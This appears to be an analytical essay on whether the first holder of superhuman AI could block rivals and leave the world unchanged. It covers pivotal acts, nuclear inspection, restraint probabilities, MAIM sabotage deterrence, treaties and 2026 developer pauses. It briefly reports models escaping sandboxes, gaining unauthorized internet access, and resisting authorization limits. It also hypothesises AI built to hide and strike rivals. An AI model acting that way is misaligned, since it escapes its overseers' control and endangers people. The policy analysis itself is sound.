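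Bostrom came to a similar conclusion about dangerous technologies in general. He hypothesizes that at some level of technology, civilization almost certainly gets destroyed unless it greatly improves on today's limited capacity for preventive policing and global governance. *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, a response by the economist Robin Hanson, quotes Bostrom's thought experiment in which anyone could make a nuclear bomb from glass, a metal object and a battery. In that scenario, governments might ban physics research or try to eliminate one of the materials, and societies might break down into civil wars fought with nuclear weapons.

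Preventive policing would stop individuals and small groups from doing things that are already illegal, while global governance would stop states from taking risks that serve their own interests. Bostrom, quoted in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis by Bostrom*, argues that stabilizing a vulnerable world in general would require developing both capacities. He considers this a reason to support stronger surveillance, though other considerations could outweigh it. According to The Next Web (2019), he does not claim the hypothesis is true, only that nobody should be confident it is false.

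Falling costs would let many more people build dangerous AI, which would make it harder to block. While a dangerous system needs $50 million worth of hardware, an agreement among a few governments and companies could cover most of the possible builders. Once it needs $15,000 worth, the enforcer has to worry about individuals, much as in the thought experiment with glass and batteries.

*On the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects that few people want to cause a global catastrophe and that technology might not have to keep advancing. The first point is less reassuring about AI than about bombs, because someone could build a dangerous AI system in order to get rich or cure a disease. The second may be true, but anyone using superhuman AI only to block rivals would have to stop a line of research that people all over the world wanted to pursue.

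Unlike a mere delay, a singleton would push the world back whenever someone tried to leave its old course. Bostrom thinks a singleton might be "perpetually stable" if surveillance, mind control and other security technologies let it prevent challenges from within. A worldwide singleton would also lack some of the protections that limit bad government today. If a state now adopts a ruinous economic system, its people can emigrate, other states can overtake it and reformers can point to better examples abroad.

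### The comparison with nuclear inspection

Supporters of a narrower scheme could point to nuclear inspection. The International Atomic Energy Agency checks nuclear material in most countries, and hardly anyone outside the industry ever meets an inspector. A similar agency for AI could check only chip factories and large data centers. People would keep their governments, jobs and privacy, and the enforcer could be powerful in that one small area without running the world.

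Using superhuman AI only to block rivals is quite plausible for the first years. A project that needs tens of millions of dollars' worth of specialized chips leaves traces that inspectors could look for without reading anyone's messages. Ordinary people might know about the inspections only from the news.

The comparison gets weaker with time, because physics sets the amount of material a bomb needs. The agency treats 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium as roughly enough to make a nuclear weapon. If that amount had fallen by a factor of 1.5 each year, inspectors would have been looking for about 430 grams after ten years and 7.5 grams after twenty. They could not have found such small amounts by visiting a limited number of known sites.

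Nuclear inspection has also disrupted daily life little, partly because it doesn't have to succeed every time. Five countries had tested nuclear weapons when the Non-Proliferation Treaty opened for signature in 1968. Nine have them now, counting Israel, which has never confirmed it. Inspectors can report a violation, but they can't overrule a government that expels them, as North Korea did. The world has survived these failures so far, but a single failure could end a block on superhuman AI, since a rival with its own system might be able to resist any further enforcement.

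An AI inspectorate with similarly limited powers would therefore leave the world much as it is but could not guarantee that rivals would be blocked. If it could also override any government, it would be a singleton, even if its only task were blocking rivals. The narrow scheme is most convincing as a way to gain a decade or two, or as a lasting arrangement if methods stop improving while dangerous AI still needs enough hardware to be easily noticed. States could also run such a scheme together, which would avoid giving one holder the power but would work only as long as they kept agreeing.

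### Why a lone company might not get that far

Critch's *"Pivotal Act" Intentions* (2022) raises different objections, aimed at AI companies that plan to do the blocking themselves. It argues against the idea that the first company to build safe, very capable AI should use it to shut down every other project by force.

Critch argues that merely intending to block rivals with superhuman AI would cause harm long before a company had the AI. Other organizations would distrust the company and refuse to cooperate with it. Its staff would need to accept a hostile attitude toward the rest of the world, and as the company grew they would start to distrust each other as well. Rivals who learned of the plan from departing employees would fear for their property and even their safety, so they would race harder and take more risks to build the AI first. If the company did build it, it would be under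 pressure to act quickly, before anyone could stop it.

Critch accepts that very capable AI could cause human extinction, and that if the world lets unsafe projects continue, one of them probably will. But it doesn't follow that the first company to succeed has to stop the others itself. Before the company has AI powerful enough for that, it will probably have surprising capabilities that it can demonstrate to influential outsiders, who could then support regulation. Critch even favors developing ways to shut down runaway AI in an emergency, as long as AI companies aren't the ones planning to use them. In the later post, Critch suggests that many states and institutions could each do part of the work, so the world doesn't change all at once.

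Some readers replied that supporters of pivotal acts are just more pessimistic about persuading governments, and aren't making a logical mistake. One asked what good it does to call something the UN's job if nobody can convince the UN to care. Whether governments can be persuaded seems to be the main disagreement, since people who expect them to act have little reason to want a company to do it alone.

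Critch's objections bear on whether the world could stay unchanged, even if the pessimists are right about governments. A company can't quietly freeze the world if its rivals and its own government can see what it is preparing to do. They might seize its system, sabotage it or rush to build their own. The company would need to gain an overwhelming lead before the others reacted, or keep its intentions secret from them for years. A reply in the discussion of Dai's post adds that the danger continues after a successful act. The operators would have an extremely powerful AI that follows orders, governments would want to take it, and by acting alone the operators would have made international politics much less stable.

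Defeating all outside rivals would not necessarily gain much time either. Thomas Cederborg argued in 2024, in a post in LessWrong's *Pivotal Acts* listing, that pressure could also come from within.

### An AI safe enough to block

A holder might say that using its AI for anything more than blocking rivals would be too dangerous. This would be a good reason if blocking were simple enough for a limited system to do safely. But according to LessWrong's *Nanny AI*, Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon argued that building a safe Nanny AI would require solving most, if not all, of the problems involved in building an AI that reliably acts in humanity's interest.

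Goertzel finds this implausible. He considers keeping an AI's goals stable while it redesigns itself to become vastly more intelligent a deep philosophical and technical problem, whereas a Nanny is "merely" a very large engineering project. The Nanny would be only moderately more intelligent than people, and its designers would build in strong inhibitions against changing its goals or rapidly increasing its intelligence. Dai also sees a difference, rating the difficulty of making a pivotal tool safe as medium and that of making a safe AI that runs the world according to human values as very high.

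But a blocker has to be safe in unusually demanding conditions. It must recognize new methods, deal with people trying to deceive it, and decide when to interfere with a foreign laboratory or government. Its mistakes could start a war. Arbital also argues that most tasks important enough to be pivotal seem to require general intelligence, which makes it hard to find one that a much safer AI could do.

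By comparison, an AI that designs medicines could work on isolated computers, and people could test each result before using it. An AI that looks for mathematical proofs can be even more restricted, because a computer can check each proof. Arbital lists curing cancer and proving the Riemann hypothesis as examples of achievements that would not settle the future of AI.

A holder that trusted its system to police the whole world could hardly object on safety grounds to letting it design medicines under supervision. The holder might still refuse some uses for reasons other than safety. It might fear that new discoveries would help its rivals, or that people would stop accepting its control once they saw what else the system could do. But if it left nearly all of the system's abilities unused, that would be its choice, and people would keep dying of diseases that the system might be able to cure.

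## Whether the holder would leave the rest of its power unused

If the block works, one company or government controls the only superhuman AI and has to decide what else to do with it. Unless the holder has built something like Tegmark's Gatekeeper, it faces this choice again whenever someone wants something the system could provide.

### Why a front-runner might hold back

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom asks whether a front-runner with a decisive strategic advantage would use it to form a singleton, and he thinks it plausible that it would. He defines a decisive strategic advantage as a lead in technology and other resources large enough to achieve complete world domination. Whether the first project to build superhuman AI would have one depends largely on how fast AI improves at that stage. A lead of a few months could be decisive if AI goes from human level to far beyond it in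 days, but rivals would have time to catch up if that took decades.

He also gives reasons why human organizations might hold back, which Dialogue Review's *Superintelligent takeover* summarizes. One is that people don't like to gamble everything they have. Few would stake all their wealth on a 50% chance of doubling it, because a second million is worth less to them than the first. If the value of wealth *x* is √*x*, for example, the bet is worth taking only when the chance *p* of winning satisfies

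$$p\sqrt{2x} > \sqrt{x}, \qquad \text{or} \qquad p > 0.71.$$

Another reason to hold back is distrust within the group. If 60 people out of 100 can seize power and exclude the other 40, then 35 of those 60 can later exclude the other 25, so anyone who joins the first takeover has to worry about being excluded in a second. The loss of lives, money and public support in a takeover might also be too great.

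These reasons apply much less to a holder that already blocks all its rivals. Such a holder is a singleton, or close to one, so it has already taken the gamble and made most of the sacrifices. Letting its AI design a vaccine would risk little of what it has gained. AI could also make further steps less harmful. Bostrom imagines a power that could disarm every other country without killing anyone, and asks whether it would show the same restraint as a government that had to bomb cities. Of the reasons for restraint, only distrust remains, and its effect is hard to predict. Factions that fear each other might agree to leave the system idle, or one of them might use it before the others can.

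### The American nuclear monopoly

Bostrom's main historical example is the period from 1945 to 1949, when only the United States had atomic bombs. Some people wanted to use force to make that advantage permanent. The philosopher Bertrand Russell at times supported threatening the Soviet Union with war to stop it from getting the bomb, and the mathematician John von Neumann was a prominent advocate of preventive war.

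The American government tried a more peaceful approach with the Baruch Plan, which it presented to the United Nations in June 1946. An international agency would have controlled dangerous nuclear activities everywhere, and the United States would have given up its bombs once the controls were working. Permanent members of the Security Council would have lost their veto on nuclear matters, so that none of them could block its own punishment. Stalin rejected the plan because the United States and its allies could easily have outvoted the Soviet side.

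The United States did not use force to prevent the Soviet Union from testing its first bomb in August 1949, partly because of moral objections and public opinion, and partly because of military weakness. It had about nine bombs in mid-1946 and about 50 two years later. In May 1949 a secret committee under Lieutenant General Hubert Harmon estimated that atomic attacks on 70 Soviet cities would reduce the country's industrial capacity by 30 to 40%. The committee did not expect this to force a surrender or stop a Soviet advance into Western Europe. American leaders also thought they had more time, because the CIA considered mid-1953 the most likely date for a Soviet bomb.

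So the United States may never have had a decisive strategic advantage. It chose not to start a terrible war that it might not have won, which is much less surprising than choosing not to use a system that could get its owner almost anything at little risk. The monopoly is also a poor precedent for blocking rivals, since only the United States could have stopped rival programs, and it let the most important one succeed.

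The comparison between superhuman AI and the bomb is weakest on what the technology can do. A bomb can be used to destroy or threaten, but not to cure a disease or do research, so nobody is worse off if it stays in storage. Superhuman AI is more like a nuclear reactor, which has uses in medicine and research. The United States adopted those uses quickly. In August 1946, a year after Hiroshima, staff at a reactor in Oak Ridge, Tennessee, that had made plutonium for the bomb project sent radioactive carbon to a cancer hospital in St. Louis.

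The United States decided against preventive war but still used its nuclear monopoly in other ways. During the Berlin crisis of 1948 it sent B-29s, the type of plane that had bombed Hiroshima, to bases in Britain, and by mid-1949 it had about 170 atomic bombs.

### Pressures to use the system

Observer's *Dario Amodei Warns of A.I.’s Direst Risks* (2026) reports that Amodei, in a January 2026 essay, called AI "such a glittering prize" that civilization finds it very difficult to restrain. He was writing about an industry with many competitors. A holder that had blocked all of them would have an even larger prize, because nobody could undercut its prices. The world produces more than $110 trillion in goods and services a year, so a company that captured 1% of that would take in over a trillion dollars.

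A company's investors would notice if it refused to use the rest of its power. Anthropic raised $81 billion when it went public in November 2026, the largest public offering on record, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. It's hard to imagine shareholders who invested that much agreeing to withhold the company's best product permanently. Money would matter less to a government, which can raise taxes, or to a group that no longer had to answer to investors.

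Such holders would still care about security, so they would need research to keep up with people trying to evade the block. Sooner or later there would also be a pandemic, a war or a financial crisis that the AI might be able to stop. A leader who refused to use it would be responsible for the result, while a leader who used it would find it hard to switch off afterwards, particularly if the emergency had no clear end.

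The most persistent pressure to use the power would probably come from people who are ill. The United Nations' *World Population Prospects 2024* puts deaths worldwide at about 62 million a year. If superhuman AI could prevent only a tenth of them, each year of refusal would mean about six million preventable deaths. The people pleading for cures would include voters, the holder's own staff and their families, and eventually its leaders.

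People already make similar arguments against much milder restraint. Tim Fist and Saif Khan of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, want the US government to prepare to slow AI development if necessary. But in *Should we "pace" AI self-improvement?*, they warn against slowing it lightly, because AI could bring new cures and abundant robotic labor. Participants on ChinaTalk's podcast *ModelTalk* discussed the cancer cures that would be lost to an eighteen-month pause. Those benefits depend on AI that nobody has built yet, whereas the holder would be refusing to use a system that already existed.

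The holder could make an exception for medicine and refuse everything else. With little adjustment, this would fit the broad sense of "status quo" that Baum and colleagues allow. Halving deaths would add at most about a billion people over 30 years, and the world has grown by a billion roughly every 12 years since the late 1980s. Allowing only medicine is more believable than leaving the system idle, but it would be hard to stop there. A holder that had cured cancer would have to explain to hungry people why it wouldn't also design better crops, and to poor countries why it wouldn't provide cheap energy.

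People inside the organization would also compete with one another. Someone with access could ask the system how to win a promotion, discredit a colleague or get around the rules on its use, and nobody outside might ever know. Colleagues who suspected this would have a reason to do the same. If five officials each had a 0.2% chance per year of getting the system into wider use, the chance that at least one of them would succeed would be about 1% a year.

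### How restraint decays

A 1% yearly chance seems small, but the holder has to keep refusing every year. If it abandons its restraint with probability *h* each year, independently of what happened before, the chance that the restraint lasts *T* years is

$$(1-h)^T.$$

With *h* at 1%, restraint has a 37% chance of lasting a century and about a 0.004% chance of lasting a millennium.

| Yearly chance of abandoning restraint | Lasts 30 years | Lasts a century | Lasts a millennium |
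|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 21% | 0.6% | practically zero |
| 1% | 74% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 0.1% | 97% | 90% | 37% |
| 0.01% | 99.7% | 99% | 90% |

Nobody knows which row is right. The best-known example of lasting restraint is that no country has used a nuclear weapon in war since August 1945. An 81-year run would have a 44% chance if the yearly risk were 1%, and a 92% chance if it were 0.1%, so the record is only weak evidence about which rate is right. Refraining from a nuclear attack is also easier than refraining from using a cure, because a nuclear attack invites retaliation.

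Uncertainty about the yearly risk makes very long restraint more likely than the 1% row implies. Suppose the risk is equally likely to be 0.1%, because the holder has built a culture of refusal, or 2%, because it hasn't. The average is about 1%, but the chance of lasting a millennium is 18%, nearly all of it from the first case. The chance of lasting a century rises proportionally much less, from 37% at a steady 1% risk to 52%. The risk could also fall over time as refusing became a habit, or rise as more people learned what the system could do.

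The holder could try to remove the risk by having the AI refuse any later order to do more, including the holder's own. If this worked, the yearly chance of the restraint ending could be close to zero, and the restraint might last as long as the AI did. But as with the Gatekeeper, nobody could change course after a mistake or in an emergency, however many people wanted to. Binding all future leaders would itself be one of the most consequential things anyone could do with superhuman AI.

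### What AI developers did in 2026

No AI developer has a decisive strategic advantage today. Amodei estimates that leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. Still, developers have repeatedly had to decide whether to hold back their most capable systems. They have often restricted public access while continuing to use the models for their own research.

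Anthropic held back its Mythos model from February to June 2026. According to *Same Song, New Ticker*, a skeptical blog post from Tech Trenches, Amodei later wrote that this had probably lost Anthropic much of a lead of several months. In September OpenAI delayed the release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Beaumont (2026), in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, reports that the model had become more persistent at completing tasks, and that the company's head of safety systems said it "didn't quite meet the bar" for avoiding unauthorized behavior.

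Keeping AI from the public is no sign that its owner is leaving it unused. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes separate stages for research, use by staff and public release, with a safety review before each move to the next, so a company that works this way can benefit from a model long before anyone outside does. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish agreed with METR that AI was speeding up the company's research, although he found it hard to say by how much.

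Developers have also paused training. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reports that in August 2026 OpenAI paused some of its frontier training and moved resources to safety after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, the isolated environment meant to contain it. From September 20 to October 1, OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models after a research model gained limited internet access. Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* reports that OpenAI then restarted training without live internet access.

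OpenAI's leaders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, later cited the competitive disadvantage of the September pause as a reason for standards that would apply to every developer. They also wrote that they would rather never build superintelligence than lose human control over the future (News, *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control*, 2026). This doesn't commit them to leaving a controllable superintelligence unused.

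Amodei set out Anthropic's position in two essays. The first, "We Must Pace the Frontier", appeared in September and proposed three steps, according to Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026). First, Anthropic would give outside evaluators access similar to that of its employees. Second, companies in democracies would agree on common standards and limits to the pace of progress, which would require an antitrust exemption. Third, democracies would negotiate with authoritarian governments, perhaps for a speed limit on AI that improves itself. Anthropic committed only to the first step, and Infobae points out that giving evaluators access is not the same as slowing down.

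Amodei thought that even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger if developers used it to improve alignment. Știrile ProTV's *Încă un semnal de alarmă în privința Inteligenței Artificiale* also quotes Joe Benton, who had just left an Anthropic safety team. Benton wrote that many safety researchers feel their companies are trapped in a race, because less conscientious developers will take their place if they stop.

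In the second essay, on November 30, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining, the first main stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks. In a passage quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), he wrote that the time would go mainly toward protecting the model from theft and improving its alignment. As an experiment, Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research that makes later models more capable. Safety and security research is exempt. Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days, but he still considers a full stop to AI development infeasible and undesirable.

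The training delay may make very little difference. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) uses the AI Futures Project's model of AI progress to estimate that it postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days, though Lifland thinks this is slightly too low. Other research at Anthropic continues during the delay. The 14-day wait would do more if the company kept it up throughout the period of rapid progress, because it would apply to each new model. Lifland estimates that it would then delay full automation of AI research by about two weeks and automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks.

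Gould and Bostock (2026) used the same group's model in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* and estimated that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days. The effect is limited because researchers can keep working with the previous AI model, which is only slightly worse. All these estimates depend on a forecast of how AI will speed up its own development, so the exact number of days shouldn't be taken too seriously.

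Outsiders can't easily check the delay either. Tech Trenches notes that only Anthropic knows the original start date and decides when the safety work is finished. The blog accepts that the company probably did move the date, since it had mentioned a delay in its investor filing, where a false statement would carry legal risk. But Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 ten days after the first essay, and two more models three weeks before the second. Its shares rose 15.9% on the day of the second essay, although index funds also had to buy the stock that day. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz grants that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing even when that hurts the company, but adds that at other times it doesn't.

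These decisions are evidence that AI companies can give up some time and revenue even when competitors might overtake them, but only weak evidence that a holder would leave superhuman AI unused. Both companies slowed down to use more capable AI safely later, and neither stopped using the AI it already had. Even the AI Futures Project, which wants a much longer pause, aims to prevent dangerous AI only until people know with high confidence how to build it safely.

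A holder without rivals would at least be free of the pressure that Altman, Brockman and Benton describe. It could wait decades without anyone overtaking it, so it may be more patient than today's short pauses suggest. But it would also have time to test each use carefully and begin with the safest, which would make it harder to justify never starting.

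## Whether deterrence or agreement could hold the world still

A sole holder of superhuman AI could be patient about using it, but there may never be one. If the leading developers stay only months apart, several companies or governments could have superhuman AI at about the same time, and none could block the rest. The world might still stay on its present course if each was too afraid of the others to use its AI for anything dramatic, or if they all agreed not to.

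### Why several holders might attack each other

A post on the forum LessWrong, *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?*, argues that such a balance would not last. It assumes that developers have learned to make AI that reliably follows orders. The people in charge will probably want an obedient AI rather than one that acts for humanity as a whole, because they like power and prefer their own values to the average of everyone else's. If AI improves fairly slowly, the first owners can stop everyone else only by hacking into rival projects and then monitoring the world, which might fail or start a nuclear war. So they hesitate, and more and more people come to own AI that can improve itself.

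Eventually one of these owners tells an AI to hide. It could build robotic factories, underground or far from Earth if necessary, use them to become more intelligent, and attack once it had a weapon that would work. The post compares this to a Prisoner's Dilemma played only once, with a growing number of players. In this game, each player does better by betraying the others, whatever the others do, but everyone would be better off if nobody did.

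A game with two owners shows what the argument depends on. Suppose victory is worth 100 to an owner, peace is worth 60, and defeat or a ruinous war is worth nothing. A surprise strike wins with probability *p* and otherwise starts the ruinous war. If both owners strike, each has an even chance of going first. One owner's average payoffs are then:

| | The rival waits | The rival strikes |
|---|---|---|
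| **Wait** | 60 | 0 |
| **Strike** | 100*p* | 50*p* |

If strikes succeed 90% of the time, an owner who strikes gets 90 instead of 60 if the rival waits, and 45 instead of 0 if the rival strikes. Both owners therefore strike and average 45 each, when they could have had 60 each by waiting. This is the situation the post describes.

If strikes succeed less than 60% of the time, it is better to wait as long as the rival waits too. Peace can then last, but only while each owner trusts the other enough. An owner who thinks the rival will strike with probability *q* does better to strike first when

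$$100p(1-q) + 50pq > 60(1-q), \qquad \text{or} \qquad q > \frac{60-100p}{60-50p}.$$

When *p* is 50%, an owner should strike if the rival seems more than 29% likely to do so. The threshold rises to 67% when *p* is 30% and to 91% when *p* is 10%. Mild suspicion can therefore start a war if attack and defense are evenly matched, but not if attacks nearly always fail.

Secrecy matters mainly because it raises *p*. An owner that discovers a rival's hidden factories can destroy them, spread its own computers over more sites or prepare to retaliate. Eli Tyre, whom the post quotes, reached a similar conclusion by asking what kind of weapon would decide such a conflict. It would have to favor the attacker or the more intelligent side, and it would have to be possible to build cheaply or secretly. Tyre thinks such a weapon is likely to exist, in effect because attackers can choose whichever weapon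 fits best. But superhuman AI would also help defenders, for example by repairing software before anyone could attack it, and nobody knows which side would gain more.

One commenter saw a contradiction in the post. If the first attack wins, the first group with superhuman AI could have stopped everyone else, and the AI would never have spread. The post's author replied that the ability would be the same but people would differ in their willingness to use it. Decent owners would hesitate to risk mass destruction, so the worst owner would tend to move first. After the discussion, the author came to expect the first groups to try to block the others even at some risk. The author also thought the world could survive a handful of superhuman AIs controlled by a few governments, "but not indefinitely".

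The chance of avoiding war falls sharply as the number of owners grows. If each owner has an independent 0.1% chance per year of starting a war, three owners have a 74% chance of avoiding one for a century. Nine owners, as many as there are nuclear-armed states, have a 41% chance. A hundred owners have a chance of about 1 in 22,000.

Even if peace lasted, the owners would need their AI to search for hidden factories, protect their networks and keep up with one another's weapons research. Fear of a first strike could therefore preserve the balance of power while technology changed very quickly. To keep technology on its old path as well, the owners would have to trust one another enough to leave most of their AI's abilities unused.

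### Deterrence by sabotage

States might avoid this situation by stopping one another before anyone had superhuman AI. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that if one state made an aggressive bid to dominate the world through AI, its rivals would sabotage the project. The paper calls the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. Under MAIM, states threaten to sabotage a project before it succeeds, rather than to retaliate after an attack as in nuclear deterrence. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) compares MAIM to American efforts to disrupt Iran's nuclear program.

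For deterrence to work, states must be able to see what their rivals are building. Hendrycks and Khoja think they can, because the most advanced AI needs billions of dollars' worth of hardware, in data centers too large and hot to hide easily underground, and most AI companies have poor security against spies. States also need credible threats. They could hack a project, cut off its supply of chips for months or years, or bomb its data centers. Hendrycks and Khoja recommend an escalation ladder, in which states start with milder sabotage and make clear what would provoke something worse.

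Finally, states need some understanding of which activities would provoke sabotage. The main red line that Hendrycks and Khoja propose is an "intelligence recursion", in which AI does AI research entirely by itself. They distinguish this from today's research, in which AI assists people.

Critics doubt that the threat would deter anyone. Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND, a research organization, point out that a state that gives up its project loses it, and so does a state whose project gets sabotaged, so a state may lose little by trying. The game with two owners shows how much this matters. Suppose a secret project is worth 90 on average if nobody detects it. If rivals do detect it, with probability *d*, they sabotage it, and the state returns to a peace worth 60 but pays an extra cost *c*. The threat deters the state only if

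$$d(60-c) + 90(1-d) < 60, \qquad \text{or} \qquad d > \frac{30}{30+c}.$$

If the extra loss is 30, rivals need to detect more than half of such projects, and if it is 10, more than three quarters. If it is zero, the state is no worse off for trying, even if detection is certain.

Hendrycks and Khoja answer that a determined state would have to spend heavily on protecting its project, leaving less for research, and that each refusal to negotiate would give its rivals more reason to act. They also think MAIM could be useful even if it didn't prevent superintelligence, since it could push states toward less dangerous methods. That may be true, but such a shift would do little to keep the world on its present course.

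A harder problem is whether rivals can see each other's progress. Jason Ross Arnold argues in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* that they can't see it well enough, and warns of sudden advances that surprise everyone. David Abecassis objects that a recursion might take only days or weeks, leaving no time to respond. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most projections put it at months to years, and that inspections could let states agree on an earlier red line.

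METR's study of Anthropic suggests that even months might not be enough. METR had the company's cooperation and internal data, but could still give only a wide range for how much progress had sped up. A foreign spy agency would have much less information. It would also have to distinguish research that relies heavily on AI from research that AI does alone, and a company could move from one to the other gradually over many months.

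Hendrycks and Khoja argue that red lines don't have to be precise. American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, and rivals seem unwilling to test how destructive it would have to be. But a state that shut down another's power grid would know it had done something drastic, whereas one whose researchers let AI do a little more each month might cross the line without intending to. Its rivals might also wrongly believe it had crossed the line.

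*The Jackpot Jinx or why Superintelligence Strategy is wrong* argues that MAIM does not lead to a Nash equilibrium, in which no state could do better by changing only its own strategy. It says miscalculation becomes more likely when states are uncertain who will sabotage what. Responding to similar concerns, Hendrycks and Khoja say that the race to superintelligence creates the danger whether or not anyone adopts MAIM, and that clearer threats and better communication would reduce that danger.

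Wildeford's *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* also criticizes the comparison with nuclear deterrence. According to Hendrycks and Khoja, Wildeford and Oscar Delaney doubt that one state could get far enough ahead to dominate the others, since the United States and China are probably only months apart. They also doubt that governments would see the danger in time. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that a recursion could quickly turn a lead of months into an overwhelming one, and that intelligence agencies routinely spy on rivals' technology and prepare to disrupt it.

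Even if Hendrycks and Khoja are right on all these points, MAIM only postpones superhuman AI. They hope it will hold off destabilizing projects "for some years", until states can move to a form of deterrence that is easier to verify. *Superintelligence Strategy* foresees a supervised path to superintelligence after that. The threat depends on large, vulnerable data centers. A state that already had superhuman AI might be able to protect its data centers, or do without large ones as dangerous AI got cheaper to build. While MAIM held, states could use any AI below the red line as widely as they liked, including to speed up research.

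### Treaties that limit AI

A treaty could set the limit lower and let everyone check that it is being kept. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, drafted one for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that thinks superintelligence built with present methods would probably cause human extinction. The United States and China would lead the agreement, and other countries would join later.

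The draft bans training runs that use more than 10²⁴ operations and requires inspectors' approval for those that use between 10²² and 10²⁴. Companies had already passed the upper limit. Training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from January 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations. People could keep using existing models. Anyone with computing power equal to more than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips (about $500,000 worth in 2025) would have to move their chips to a monitored site.

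The draft also restricts research into better training methods, because a limit on computing power alone would not work for long. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better methods cut the operations needed for a given ability by a factor of three each year. Progress can also come in jumps. By one estimate, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the operations needed by a factor of seven, equal to about two years of progress. Scher and colleagues think inspectors could enforce the restrictions through interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence work, because probably only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to do this research.

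Under the agreement described in MIRI's *Summary* (2026), members could impose sanctions on countries that broke the rules and, as a last resort, use targeted cyberattacks or military force against a project. A country could leave with 12 months' notice, but it would have to cooperate while the others made sure it couldn't build superintelligence. These provisions would push the world back toward the agreed limits after a violation, as a stable equilibrium requires.

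They would work much better against a small country than against the leaders, the United States and China. These two would run the agreement by unanimous consent, so neither could outvote the other. If one started a forbidden project, the other would have to threaten sabotage or war, as it would under MAIM. The agreement would also need both countries. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped alone, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months, and that if both stopped but nobody enforced the rules elsewhere, another country would catch up in a couple of years.

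The proposed halt would last as long as necessary, potentially decades. The proposal suggests lifting it once researchers have a record of solving alignment problems over many years, experts agree on how to make superintelligence safe, and a cautious international project is ready to build it. MIRI describes the halt's purpose as "breathing room". A halt of several decades could keep the world recognizable for a generation or more, but only because superhuman AI had not arrived.

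The draft agreement would be much less useful after transformative AI arrived. Scher and colleagues want development to stop before anyone trains AI that could automate AI research, because once such AI existed, governments would have to control how people ran it as well as how they trained new systems. The draft concentrates on training, and they say controls on use would have to be more invasive. In 2025 they thought the agreement would be sufficient if governments adopted it immediately, but warned that progress in AI could weaken it. Since then, AI has sped up research at Anthropic considerably.

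In *Keep the Future Human* (2025), Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, does propose a limit on use. He would cap the computing that goes into any AI system at 10²⁷ operations in total and 10²⁰ per second. If a human brain performs 10¹⁵ operations a second, the figure Erdil and Besiroglu use, a system at the speed limit would have the computing power of 100,000 brains. Aguirre intends the caps mainly to prevent a runaway to superintelligence. To discourage other dangerous systems, he would make developers strictly liable for harm from AI that combines high autonomy, generality and capability. Companies could still build "Tool AI", which lacks at least one of these properties or stays under reliable human control.

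Aguirre expects such tools to change the world a great deal. He quotes the economist Michael Webb, who thought language models of GPT-4's generation were enough to power 20 or 30 years of "incredible economic growth". So even if a treaty completely prevented superhuman AI, the world could still end up on a very different course from today's.

Aguirre's enforcement method is the part of the plan most relevant to a world that already has superhuman AI. Manufacturers can build chips that stop running after a set time unless a regulator renews permission, and a chip could require signed permission from several regulators. In principle, five governments could agree that superhuman AI would run only when three of them approved, and only for a few purposes. They could then leave most of its abilities unused without having to trust a single party with control of it.

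But at least three governments would have to keep refusing wider use, despite the medicine and growth they were giving up. A country that could make its own advanced chips could also leave out the lock. Aguirre notes that militaries have chosen not to create cloned or genetically engineered soldiers, though they probably could. But he concedes that the world has a poor record of preventing major powers from developing a technology they strongly want. Superhuman AI has many more attractive uses than cloned soldiers.

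Aguirre doesn't present his limits as permanent. He expects them to get harder to maintain as hardware and methods improve. He also thinks humanity might later choose to build AI it can control, or even decide that machines would run the world better. He wants people to make that decision together, with a deep scientific understanding of AI, and not in a race between companies.

### What governments have proposed

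Official proposals are much weaker than these. At an AI safety summit in Barbados on November 23, 2026, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked countries to develop a "multilateral framework for AI risk management" within a year, with independent oversight, as Arab News' *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* reports. According to The Express Tribune's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026), countries could start by agreeing on safety measures, a testing regime and basic oversight requirements.

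Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) reports that participants at the summit also proposed regional pools of chips to give every country a basic level of computing power. They urged support for an international initiative to keep the most advanced AI under human control. The two proposals are compatible if inspectors can monitor the pools, but involving more sites and governments would make a treaty like MIRI's harder to enforce.

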